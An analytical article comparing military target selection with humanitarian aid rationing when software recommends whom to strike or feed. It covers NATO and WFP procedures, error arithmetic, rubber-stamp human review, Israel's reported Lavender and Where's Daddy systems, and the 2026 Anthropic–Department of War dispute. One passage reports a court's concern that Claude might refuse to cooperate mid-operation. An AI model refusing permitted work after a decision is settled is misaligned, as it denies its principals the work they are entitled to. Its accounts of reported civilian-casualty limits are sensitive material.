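# Automated decisions in war: selecting targets and rationing humanitarian aid

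## How targets are chosen and how aid is rationed

Armed forces choose targets through a staff process that starts with intelligence gathering and ends with a commander's approval. Humanitarian agencies decide whom to feed through a process that runs from household surveys to a distribution point. Both now use software. Military software sorts surveillance data and flags people, buildings or vehicles as possible targets. Aid agencies' software applies eligibility rules to registers of displaced or hungry people and checks the identity of those collecting food or cash. Most of these programs are decision-support systems, which sort information or recommend an action but leave the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone activates it.

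Even though a person approves the output, responsibility for a wrongful strike or a wrongly refused ration may be hard to place. People may rely on such a system so heavily that they passively approve whatever it recommends, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Whether that happens depends on the procedure for using the software.

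### From target list to attack

NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (November 2021), divides targeting into six phases. The commander sets objectives within categories of target that the alliance's governing council has approved. Intelligence staff then list candidate targets, recording what each one is, where it is, what it does and why it matters to the enemy. A validation board, chaired by the commander or a delegate with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff, checks each candidate against the law and the rules of engagement and assesses the credibility of the sources behind it. A candidate that passes goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are limits on how or when forces may attack it. Objects that law or policy protects go on a no-strike list.

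In the third phase, planners match weapons to targets and estimate the civilian deaths and damage each attack might cause. The commander then approves a prioritised list, which amounts to a formal order to attack. Where planners cannot reduce the expected civilian harm, they brief the commander, who approves or cancels the engagement. Tactical units plan and carry out the missions. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage, including civilian casualties, and recommend whether to strike again, which starts the next round of targeting.

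NATO warns that calling something a "target" does not make it lawful to attack, so a legal assessment has to come before any engagement. It also requires formal records of decisions and the advice behind them, especially at validation and the commander's approval. Both provisions bear on later arguments about responsibility.

This full sequence applies to deliberate targeting, when staff have time to plan. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that were unexpected or found too late for deliberate targeting, usually within the current 24 hours. For an unexpected target, staff must complete development, validation and prioritisation in that time. The doctrine does not cover close combat or self-defence. It describes how NATO staffs are supposed to work. Other armed forces have their own procedures, and doctrine alone cannot establish what a headquarters did in a particular operation.

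### From needs survey to ration

Aid workers also use the word "targeting", to mean choosing who receives aid. The World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations' food aid agency, sets out the main steps in *Targeting and prioritization* (2021), its guidance for country offices. Staff begin with a needs assessment, in which they survey a representative sample of households, hold group discussions, and estimate how many people cannot meet their minimum food needs and where those people live.

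Because a sample survey cannot determine which individual households qualify for aid, analysts look for visible traits that go with hunger in the sample, such as family size or the number of dependants per working adult, and turn them into eligibility criteria. According to WFP's *Concerns Regarding the Use of Outcome Indicators During the Targeting Process* (2025), the agency picks recipients by criteria that statistically predict vulnerability or that communities have validated. Criteria may be based on area, category (such as households headed by women) or a proxy means test, a formula that estimates poverty from easily observed traits. In some places, a committee of residents draws up the list of recipients, or people apply for themselves.

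WFP says it should set the selection criteria before registering people, so that it does not collect personal data from those it will turn away. Often, though, staff apply the criteria to an existing register, such as proGres, the database of the UN refugee agency UNHCR. If that register is out of date or omits vulnerable households, the selection will have the same gaps.

Staff can set the ration by comparing the cost of a basket of essential goods with what households can afford, then providing enough food or cash to fill the gap. Funding limits what they can deliver. WFP's revenue reached a record $8 billion in 2019 but still fell $4.1 billion short of the need.

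When people collect aid, staff check that they are the intended recipients. Some operations use biometric identification, which compares a bodily trait such as a fingerprint with a stored record. People who believe the agency wrongly left them out should have a set period in which to appeal. WFP says data-based selection commonly misses eligible households because the register has wrong information about them. In these cases, staff are supposed to correct the entry, apply the criteria again and tell the household the result.

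### Where software enters

The table pairs steps that occur at roughly the same point in each process. The military entries come from Blanchard and Bruun, and the aid entries come from WFP's 2021 guidance.

| Attack | Software | Aid | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the list | Models flag people whose habits resemble those of existing suspects | Assessing need | Survey analysis; satellite images in towns |
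| Verifying a target | Programs filter intelligence on that target | Registering people | Databases of households |
| Estimating civilian harm | Maps of critical infrastructure (a proposal) | Setting eligibility | Rules, scorecards or proxy means tests |
| Choosing a weapon | A chatbot (a company's advertisement) | Fixing the ration | Calculation from survey data |
| Approval and attack | Phone-location alerts on a listed person (press reports) | Checking identity | Biometric matching |
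| Assessment | Aids to judging battle damage | Handling complaints | Criteria run again on corrected data |

The evidence for the military column is weaker than for the aid column. The phone-location alerts refer to "Where's Daddy?", a system that Israel reportedly uses, and the idea of mapping infrastructure to spare civilians comes from commentators. Blanchard and Bruun consider meaningful use of AI to set overall war aims more an aspiration than a fact. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) review systems including the American Project Maven and Israel's Lavender, and caution that outsiders can seldom establish what part a system played in a particular use of force. The aid column relies on an agency's instruction to its own staff, but practice varies from country to country.

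The word "AI" covers only some of these tools.

- A fixed formula always gives the same output for the same input, as when a program calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, an example from Nadibaidze and colleagues.
- A statistical model uses past data to estimate how strongly each trait goes with the outcome of interest, and returns a score or a probability for a new case.
- Developers train image recognition software on labelled pictures, after which it attaches labels such as "truck" or "damaged roof" to new satellite or drone images.
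- A large language model, which developers train on great quantities of text to predict the next word, produces summaries and answers on request, some of them fluent and false.

A proxy means test falls between the first two kinds. Analysts derive its weights statistically and then apply them as a fixed formula, so anyone who has the weights and the household's data can redo the calculation by hand. Many learning systems are hard even for specialists to follow from input to output, and a reviewer may find no usable explanation of why a name came up. A simple formula can still be inaccurate, but its mistakes are easier to trace.

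### Scores, thresholds and errors

In an invented village of 100 households, 40 lack food. An aid agency scores each household from 0 to 100, based on family size, housing and source of income, and helps every household that scores 50 or more. Fifty households qualify, of which 32 lack food and 18 do not. The exclusion error is the share of needy households that the rule leaves out, here 8 of 40, or 20 percent. The inclusion error is the share of recipients who are not in need, here 18 of 50, or 36 percent. When funds run short, the agency raises the threshold to 70, and 30 households qualify, 24 of them needy. The inclusion error falls to 20 percent, and the exclusion error rises to 40 percent.

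Suppose an armed force uses a program to score the same 100 houses for signs that fighters use them, and fighters use five. The program flags ten houses as possible targets and is right about four. The other six are civilian homes, or false positives. The program has misjudged only 6 of the 95 civilian homes, about 6 percent, but most of its list is wrong because real targets are rare in the village. A single accuracy figure can therefore make a system seem much more reliable than it is.

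UNHCR's *Eligibility and Prioritization*, a set of technical notes for operations in the Americas, describes vulnerability scores from 0 to 100 with thresholds that staff can adjust. In Malawi, WFP and UNHCR tested how many highly vulnerable refugees a list of simple criteria would reach. A single criterion, having school-age children in the household, missed 30.7 percent of them. Using seven criteria reduced this exclusion error to 16.9 percent but slightly increased the inclusion error.

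Those are design errors, which analysts can estimate before the agency distributes any aid. Implementation errors add to these when the selection departs from the agency's own criteria. For example, eligible mothers miss a distribution because nobody told them the time and place, or a household splits itself into several to collect extra rations. GPPi (2026), the research institute that evaluated WFP's practice, concluded that how staff and partners carry out a selection often matters more than which method they choose, and it named outdated data and weak partner capacity among the causes of error. The size of the errors across WFP's operations is unknown. WFP (2026), in its summary of the evaluation, acknowledges that it does not systematically collect data on them, but reports that its methods largely reach people who are short of food.

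### The rules that apply

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, contains three rules that any target recommendation must meet, and NATO's doctrine restates them. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and forbids attacks directed at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, but NATO members disagree about what counts as taking a direct part. This disagreement matters for software because someone has to decide which people count as examples of a fighter before a program can search for more.

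Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions require the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target proves not to be military or the expected harm proves excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, with the information reasonably available. If it is doubtful whether a normally civilian object, such as a house, is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

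An attacker can comply with all three rules and still kill civilians whose deaths it foresaw, or strike the wrong building after a reasonable check. Compliance depends on what those responsible knew, what they should reasonably have found out, and how they acted on that information.

Aid agencies work under the principle of impartiality. Devidal (2024), an adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, writes in *Lost in digital translation?* that this principle requires them to serve the most urgent cases first and to make no distinction by nationality, race, religion, class or political opinion. He calls it as difficult to achieve as it is important. Fighting closes roads, and marginalised groups stay hidden because they are afraid or because those in power want them hidden. Digital exclusion adds to the difficulty, since communities without digital connections leave little data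 for an algorithm to use. A rule can also stray from need without mentioning religion or nationality. WFP's guidance gives the example of a criterion that favours large households with children, which can leave out elderly people who live alone.

### Common ground and differences

Intelligence analysts can rarely observe directly that a man is a fighter, and aid workers rarely see what a family ate last week, so both infer these facts from traits that tend to accompany them. They have to do this before the data are complete, because a target may move, or because people are hungry and the aid budget is short.

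In both targeting and aid, the people listed have little say. Nobody tells suspected fighters that they are under suspicion, and someone wrongly identified may first learn of it when the strike comes. Aid recipients formally have a right of appeal, but they need information to use it, and WFP's evaluation found limited transparency towards the communities concerned. Devidal adds that people in need seldom have a real alternative to handing over their data for aid. He also warns that a warring party could use such data to find and attack people, though he concedes that it is virtually impossible to know whether this has happened.

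The moral difference between attacking people and refusing them aid is still large. An attack harms people whom the attacker could have left alone. A refusal of aid withholds help from people already endangered by something else, often the war itself, and an agency with too little food must refuse somebody. A cautious armed force sets a high threshold and leaves doubtful cases off the list, while a cautious relief agency in a life-saving operation sets a low one. WFP tolerates less exclusion error in such operations, although every ration that goes to a household without need may be missing somewhere else. A commander who learns of a false positive after the strike cannot reverse the harm, whereas an agency that learns of its mistake can put the household back on the list, too late for the meals already missed but perhaps in time for the next distribution.

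## When a recommendation becomes a decision

A commander who approves a target and an aid officer who signs a distribution list both rely on work already done by other people or a program. That work is advice if it leaves the question open for someone else to decide. To decide is to choose one option over another for reasons one has weighed, while being able to choose differently. If the officer who signed weighed nothing or had no real way to choose otherwise, the approval is a decision in form only. The recommendation has then become the decision, and the officer would have approved a wrong output as easily as a right one.

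### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Diplomats and lawyers usually distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems by whether a person has to order the attack. In *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, the legal researcher Rosa Villar writes that autonomous weapons execute targeting decisions, while decision-support systems inform them. Both may pick out targets, and the same image recognition model could serve in either. It is decision support if engineers connect it to an analyst's screen, and part of an autonomous weapon if they connect it to a drone's firing controls.

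The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to leave their users "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive covers only weapon systems, so a program that only ranks names for an analyst would seem to fall outside it, even if the ranking in practice determines whom aircraft attack. A Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write the same phrase into law, in sections on military AI as well as autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The phrase doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate. The term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning either, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out, and people often use it for any weapon that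 works without constant human control.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, fell out over this line. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's large language model, Claude, since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that the company's terms for military users banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

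On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both target selection and the attack (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He did not rule them out permanently, and wrote that they might prove critical to national defence. But he objected that today's most advanced AI is too unreliable to power them, and that without proper oversight they cannot be trusted to show the judgment of professional troops. He called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital, and accepted that the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions.

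The department denied wanting what Anthropic refused to supply. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the same day that it did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", but that it wanted Claude for all lawful purposes. AP's *US military would only use Anthropic’s AI technology in legal ways* noted that he did not detail what that would include. On 27 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, demanded "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose. He accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces, and ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

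The courts have since ruled on the penalties but not on the question of human oversight. In August the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the company's exclusion from the department's supply chain under a different statute. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges found it reasonable to worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

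In public, neither side asked for weapons that attack without human involvement. They disagreed about who may set the limit, and neither said what the human involved has to do. Villar objects that Anthropic's red line seems to make a person's authorisation the central safeguard. Amodei does not claim that authorisation is enough, but his exception does not cover a program that proposes targets for a reviewer to approve, even if the review is hurried.

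The formal test is weak because it checks only whether a person approved. An officer who approved 500 names with a single click passes it, just like one who spent an hour on the file. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, call the phrase "human in the loop" too thin and propose four conditions. Staff must be able to reject an output and to trace it to its model and data, hard cases must go to a higher level, and no output may trigger force by itself. The paper promotes its authors' own design and reports no experiment, but an inspector could check each condition. Six tests cover similar ground, as well as the reviewer's time and own sources and the record of past reviews.

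### What the reviewer can find out, and how fast

A reviewer needs some information that the system did not supply. Suppose a program flags a man as a fighter and shows the reviewer his name, his score and the phone records it used. The records will agree with the score whether or not he is a fighter, because the program calculated the score from them. Live video of his house, or a report from someone who knows him, could show that the program is wrong. An aid officer who reviews a refused household is in the same position if the screen shows only a score and a register entry. The entry may list a working son who left a year ago, and the officer would need to make a phone call to find that out.

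More data of the same kind may not help a reviewer catch a mistake. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl describes software that looks for threats in the way people walk or behave. It may flag a disabled civilian whose movements were not represented in its training data. If the reviewer also expects harmless people to walk a certain way, watching more footage will only reinforce the mistake.

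Sources outside the system are useful only to a reviewer who has time to consult them. Ten reviewers on a 12-hour shift have 7,200 minutes between them if nobody takes a break. If they have 600 files and each file gets one reader, that is 12 minutes per file. If new software raises the number to 6,000 and the unit hires nobody, it is 72 seconds. A reviewer of targets can read the file, look at recent footage, check the no-strike list and telephone an analyst in 12 minutes, but can only read a summary in 72 seconds. A reviewer of appeals from households refused food can talk to the family by phone in 12 minutes, but 72 seconds may not be enough time for anyone to answer.

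Skimming the files first to pick out the doubtful ones helps less than one might expect. A 30-second skim of each of the 6,000 files takes 3,000 of the reviewers' 7,200 minutes. In the remaining 4,200 minutes they can check 350 files fully, at 12 minutes each. The other 5,650 get just the skim, which is safe only if 30 seconds is enough to spot a doubtful file. Giving every file 12 minutes would take 100 reviewers.

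In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan cites some 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours of this year's war in Iran, and doubts that operators under such time pressure can realistically question what complex systems recommend. The pace is a reason to ask how long anyone spent on each target, but the figure alone cannot answer that. It does not include the number of reviewers, and staff may have prepared many of the files long before the war.

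### Silence, refusal and the record

The effect of a review also depends on what happens if nobody acts. One targeting program might cancel a proposed strike unless an officer signs within the hour, while another launches unless an officer objects within 60 seconds. If the officer's radio fails, the second program still launches the strike. It is an autonomous weapon, even with an officer watching the screen, because it needs no further human action once someone has activated it.

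In aid, doing nothing can cause harm. If an agency automatically removes a household when its score changes, unless an officer objects, people lose their rations because nobody read their file. If the household stays on the list until an officer confirms the removal, it keeps its rations during a backlog. This rule doesn't protect new applicants, who get no food until someone opens their application.

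Reviewers must also be able to reject a recommendation without undue effort. Suppose an officer can approve a target with one click, but has to write a page and answer a colonel's questions to reject it. At the end of a long shift, approving will be the easy choice. An aid officer who wants to put a refused family back on the list may need a supervisor's signature, or may have to remove another family because the budget has no room for both. Some of this effort is justified, because anyone who adds a family to a full list should consider who loses a place. But it distorts the review when only disagreeing with the program takes effort. Marijan wants governments to give reviewers the training, time, authority and institutional support to evaluate recommendations critically.

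Past files show whether reviewers ever depart from the system's output. If they rejected 40 of the last 1,000 proposed targets and changed the timing of 90 more, somebody was using the power to overrule it. If an aid office confirmed 5,000 refusals in a row, its manager should find out why. But departures are evidence of good review only if they correct the files that were wrong. A reviewer who rejects one target in twenty at random also departs from the output, and so does an aid officer who restores aid only to his relatives.

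### Options that never appear

Someone decides which options the screen will offer before a reviewer sees it. A targeting program that lists people above a threshold may present only two options for each person, approve or reject. Other options, such as waiting a day, capturing the man, or attacking when his family is out, will come up only if a planner built them in or the reviewer thinks of them. Marijan asks whether system design gradually narrows the options that commanders consider acceptable.

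In aid, wrongly excluding people is more serious than wrongly including them. An officer who reviews the list of households selected for food can find recipients who do not need it (inclusion errors), but never sees the needy households that the rule left out (exclusion errors). A reviewer of targets also sees only the people whom the program flagged, but the mistakes that kill civilians are on that list, where the reviewer can catch them. Finding the most serious errors in an aid system requires checking a sample of refusals and looking for families who were never registered.

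The person who set the options may be a commander, a donor or a supplier. Wei and Shu worry most about suppliers, because a military can keep a person in the loop while a company's restrictions determine what that person can choose. The Department of War made a similar complaint about Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call for permission in real time whenever it wanted an exception to one of the two bans. The court treated it as undisputed, however, that the bans were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used Claude.

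### Two reviewers who approve everything

Ana and Ben each review 600 files over ten shifts. For each file, Ana opens the footage, telephones the analyst and finds that the program was right. Ben approves each file without looking. Both have an approval rate of 100 percent.

The value of such a record as evidence depends on how often the program errs. If it gets one file in 1,000 wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that 600 files contain none is 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 55 percent. Ana would then approve all 600 more often than not, even if she never missed an error. If the program gets one file in 100 wrong, the chance falls to 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2 percent, and approving all 600 would be strong evidence that nobody was checking. Ben approves every file in both cases. An inspector cannot learn the program's error rate from his approvals, because any errors he let through look like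 correct files.

The six tests do not distinguish Ana from Ben either, at least as an inspector would first apply them. Both have the same footage, the same 12 minutes, and the same default, options and right to refuse, and neither has ever departed from the output. The tests establish whether the job leaves room for a decision, but whether the person makes one depends on their conduct, such as which sources Ana opened and whom she called. Ben could fake part of that evidence by leaving files open on his screen.

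Detecting planted errors, a method also used in experiments on automation bias, is harder to fake. Suppose the inspector slips 20 false files into the next 600, and Ana rejects 18 of them while Ben rejects none. The test shows how each reviewer responds when the program is wrong, and it reveals a difference between them that the question about past departures did not. An aid office can plant files that describe fictional households. A targeting unit would also have to make sure that no planted file could lead to an attack.

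Ben can't be defended on the grounds that he decided to trust a reliable program, because he did not test it. Even an official who had tested it would have made one decision about the program, not 600 decisions about people. Whether Ben deserves blame if one of the files was wrong is a separate question.

### Does a person in the loop make force legitimate?

Villar argues that militaries turn to decision-support systems partly to gain the public acceptance that autonomous weapons lack. They also have plainer motives, including speed and the sheer volume of surveillance data. The reasoning she attacks can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

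1. As far as human control is concerned, an attack is legitimate if a person has judged with due care that it is lawful.
2. A person who has to approve each target judges with due care whether attacking it is lawful.
3. With a decision-support system, a person has to approve each target.
4. Therefore, as far as human control is concerned, attacks on the targets it recommends are legitimate.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. Critics can attack premise 1 from opposite sides. Someone who cares only about results will say that if a machine made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, insisting on human judgment would lead to more civilian deaths. Amodei's position is compatible with this argument, since his objection is largely about what the technology can reliably do today. In the Lieber Institute article, Greipl doubts what the premise assumes about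 humans. She argues that lawyers imagine a decision-maker who is rational, unbiased and in control of the technology, and that real officers are not like that.

"Legitimate" is also ambiguous. Villar defines legitimacy in war as a perception that the purpose is right, the conduct just and the outcome beneficial. By that definition, a reviewer who checks nothing can still make an attack legitimate if the public believes that he checks. Defenders of the argument need the stronger claim that the attack deserves to be accepted, which the public's belief in the review cannot support.

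Villar mainly criticizes premise 2. To apply the rule on direct participation in hostilities, an officer has to know what a person is doing at the time. She argues that a target profile built from correlations in data removes that context, and that the reviewer receives someone the system has already marked for attack. She concludes that due care is then unfeasible, which goes too far, because a reviewer with live footage and 12 minutes can recover some of the context. She also accepts that software that only displays information leaves room for judgment, and many programs both display information and make recommendations. Her weaker claim, that a reviewer's approval does not guarantee that the reviewer exercised judgment, is enough to defeat premise 2 as it stands.

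A defender could repair the premise by restricting it to reviewers who have their own sources, enough time and real freedom to refuse, and who catch errors when they occur. The argument then works, but only for a force that can produce evidence that its reviewers meet these conditions. Premise 3 needs similar care, because a commander who approves a threshold, or a list of 500 names at once, has not approved each target.

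The best defense of decision support is that commanders have always relied on filtered advice. Nobody expects a NATO general who approves a target list to read the intercepts behind it. By this reasoning, if that general is making the decision, so is a general whose list came from a program.

The reply is right that filtering does not by itself turn advice into a decision, and that critics should apply the same tests to human staffs, since a commander who signs whatever the staff puts forward is in Ben's position. But relying on software carries different risks. Fifty analysts who each write up one target a day produce few enough files that ten reviewers can spend 144 minutes on each. A program that produces 6,000 files leaves the reviewers far less time for each one. It can also repeat one mistaken assumption in every file, whereas analysts with different training would probably make different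 mistakes.

A commander can also ask staff officers why a house is on the target list, what the analyst left out and who disagreed. An aid officer can ask a village committee why it omitted a widow, and the members may be biased, but they know her. A well-designed program may keep a better record of its sources than a tired officer does, and staff who can read that record and check it against other evidence can answer the commander's questions. If the staff can only repeat the program's score, the commander has less to go on than earlier commanders did.

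## How systems recommend people and places as targets

How a program arrives at its recommendation affects what a reviewer can check. Lavender, an Israeli system, scores people by their resemblance to known fighters. The Gospel, also Israeli, proposes buildings to attack. The American Maven Smart System combines drone video, satellite images and other feeds on one planning screen. All three count as decision-support systems because an officer still has to order the attack.

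Most public knowledge of the two Israeli systems comes from intelligence officers who spoke to journalists anonymously, and the Israeli army disputes much of what they said. Human Rights Watch (2024) studied the army's publications and the press reports, but could not document when and where the army used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

### Lavender: scoring people

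The main account of Lavender is an investigation by two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, which the AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces. Six intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 described how it worked:

1. Staff give the program records of people they already regard as members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group in Gaza.
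2. Training picks out traits that these people tend to share and most other residents lack.
3. The program looks for the same traits in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100.
4. Officers set a threshold, and everyone above it becomes a possible target.
5. An officer checks the name, after which other software tracks the person to a house.

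Outsiders do not know the full list of traits. Human Rights Watch cites a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, which describes a very similar "target machine". His examples of traits include belonging to a chat group with a known militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Each has innocent explanations, especially in a war, when people flee their homes and lend each other phones. The program treats many weak signs as adding up to a strong one, but this fails if the signs share a cause, as when a family has new addresses, new phones and new chat groups because it has fled three times.

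In February 2023 the head of data science at Unit 8200 gave a lecture about a tool for finding "new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, in which developers have known examples of the group they are looking for but no confirmed examples of people outside it. Everyone else is unlabelled, including civilians and unidentified fighters. Statisticians can estimate the method's errors if the known members are a fair sample of all members, so Human Rights Watch's criticism that the process relies largely on guesswork is too strong as a judgment of the method in general. In Gaza, though, the known members probably weren't a fair sample. A senior officer, whom the investigation calls B., said the army had not routinely tracked junior members before the war. If its records covered mostly senior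 men, the program was using commanders' habits to identify foot soldiers.

Some of the people used as examples to train Lavender may not have been fighters. An officer who worked with the team that trained it said the training used data on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. A program trained this way will give high scores to other people whose phone use and travel resemble those of rescue workers. A reviewer who looks at one name at a time can't discover that the training data caused the high score.

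According to the officers, Lavender was at first only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its names by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to act on its lists without examining the raw intelligence. At its peak, the system had marked 37,000 people. The officers said that for junior targets they checked only that the person was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. This check could not detect men listed by mistake. One officer, B., called himself a "stamp of approval" and said he spent about 20 seconds on each name.

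B. also said he did dozens of these checks a day. At 20 seconds each, sixty checks would take 20 minutes, so the number of files doesn't explain why he spent so little time on each, unless other duties filled the rest of his shift. He said it was because the officers had come to trust the system, and because skipping the checks let the army produce targets faster.

Israel's armed forces (the IDF) reject this account. In *IDF Response as Sent to the Guardian*, they call the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and say it is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. They deny using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one, and say their directives require analysts to examine each target independently. UPI (2024) reported that on 7 April 2024 army spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended the use of Lavender to collect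 and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets.

The army's denial that it uses any predictive system is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which one of its officers described ranking people by their likeness to known militants and choosing a threshold. But he also said that people make the final decision, which fits the army's account. A directive can require an independent examination and officers can still skip it, but the army cannot have both insisted on the examination and told officers to treat Lavender's output as an order. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims without access to the army's systems.

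### What "90 percent accurate" can mean

Suppose a program screens 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters. It detects 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Its list contains 27,000 fighters and 9,700 other people, so 26 percent of the 36,700 names are wrong. As in the invented village, many names are wrong because real targets are rare. Someone could truthfully describe this program with any of four figures.

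| What the figure measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters whom the program flags | 27,000 of 30,000 | 90% |
| Other people whom it leaves off the list | 960,300 of 970,000 | 99% |
| All adults whom it classifies correctly | 987,300 of 1,000,000 | 98.7% |
| People on the list who are fighters | 27,000 of 36,700 | 73.6% |

A program that flagged nobody would classify 97 percent of these adults correctly but identify no fighters. A reviewer assessing a flagged person needs the figure in the last row, which is the chance that the person is a fighter.

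The 90 percent that the officers reported for Lavender seems to be of this last kind, since the staff drew their sample from people the system had already selected. If the figure is right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked had no affiliation with Hamas. The invented program could match that rate while still detecting 27,000 fighters only if it wrongly flagged no more than 3,000 of the 970,000 others, or 0.3 percent. If "90 percent accurate" instead meant that the program judged nine in ten fighters and nine in ten non-fighters correctly, it would wrongly flag 97,000 people, who would make up 78 percent of its list.

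The main reasons to doubt Lavender's accuracy figure concern how staff checked it. They compared a sample of 300 names with their own intelligence, which may contain the same mistakes as the data the program used. They also checked for affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing, so police or clerks might count as affiliated without being fighters. One of the officers asked whether a man who helps Hamas without a salary, or who left it years ago, should count as an operative. The sample size is a smaller concern, because with 300 names chance alone would usually move the result by no more than about three percentage points.

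The threshold also changed. B. said that on days when the army ran short of targets, it attacked people with lower scores, and that a looser definition brought in police and civil defence workers. An error rate measured at one threshold does not apply at a lower one. If the invented program's users lowered the threshold so that it detected 95 percent of fighters but wrongly flagged 3 percent of non-fighters, the list would grow by 20,900 names, of which 1,500 would be fighters and 19,400 would not. About 93 percent of the added names would be wrong, even though the program had not changed.

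The reported totals are hard to reconcile. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an earlier investigation with Local Call, gives Israel's estimate of Hamas's strength in Gaza as about 30,000 members. If the program was right about 90 percent of the 37,000 people it marked, it identified 33,300 operatives, which is more than the estimated total even though no program finds everyone. Members of Islamic Jihad or a broader definition of an operative could account for part of the excess. Otherwise, either the estimate was too low or the accuracy figure was too high.

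### Where's Daddy? and the limits on civilian deaths

To bomb a person, an air force also needs to know where the person will be and when. The officers said that the army's surveillance systems linked each marked person to a family home, and that programs including one called "Where's Daddy?" tracked thousands of people at once. When a phone's location indicated that the person had come home, the program alerted a targeting officer, who marked the house for bombing. The officers said a major reason for attacking people at home was that they were easier to find there than on a battlefield. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool that works this way, but could not confirm its technical details. The army "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

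An attack that starts from such an alert depends on three inferences: that the man is a fighter, that the phone is his, and that he is in the house. If each is right nine times in ten and the errors are independent, all three are right about 73 percent of the time. B. thought the phone was the weakest of the three, and said most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man, and the army then bombed that person at home. Human Rights Watch says neither phone-mast data nor a phone's GPS is accurate enough on its own for a precision attack. Live footage of the front door could correct some of these mistakes, but the investigation found several cases in which officers did not check in real time that the target was inside.

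Officers below the rank of general could put people under this kind of surveillance. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks was falling, and that in retrospect this seemed a serious decision.

Before approving an attack on a house, staff estimated how many civilians it would kill and compared the estimate with a preset limit. Sources told +972 Magazine that, for target files in general, a directive called "Collateral Damage 5" allowed officers to attack any target whose file gave an estimate of five or fewer civilian deaths. For the junior operatives whom Lavender marked, one officer said the limit in the first weeks was 20 civilians, and another said it was 15. B. said that the army attacked almost without considering civilian deaths in the first week, and that the limit later fell from 15 to five before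 rising again. The sources said that for a senior commander, the army authorised more than 100 civilian deaths on several occasions.

The limit on how many bystanders officers may kill acts as a second threshold. Officers get more targets by raising this limit or by lowering the score a person needs in Lavender. When the limit dropped to five, B. said, attacking became really difficult because the army could not bomb a house with the whole family at home.

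For comparison, the investigation cites Peter Gersten, an American general who helped direct the air campaign against the Islamic State group. He said in 2021 that the limit on expected civilian deaths in an attack on a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he had needed special permission for an attack expected to kill 15 civilians. The Israeli army denies that it judges attacks by category of target, and says its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm for every target. The law on proportionality determines whether preset limits can be lawful.

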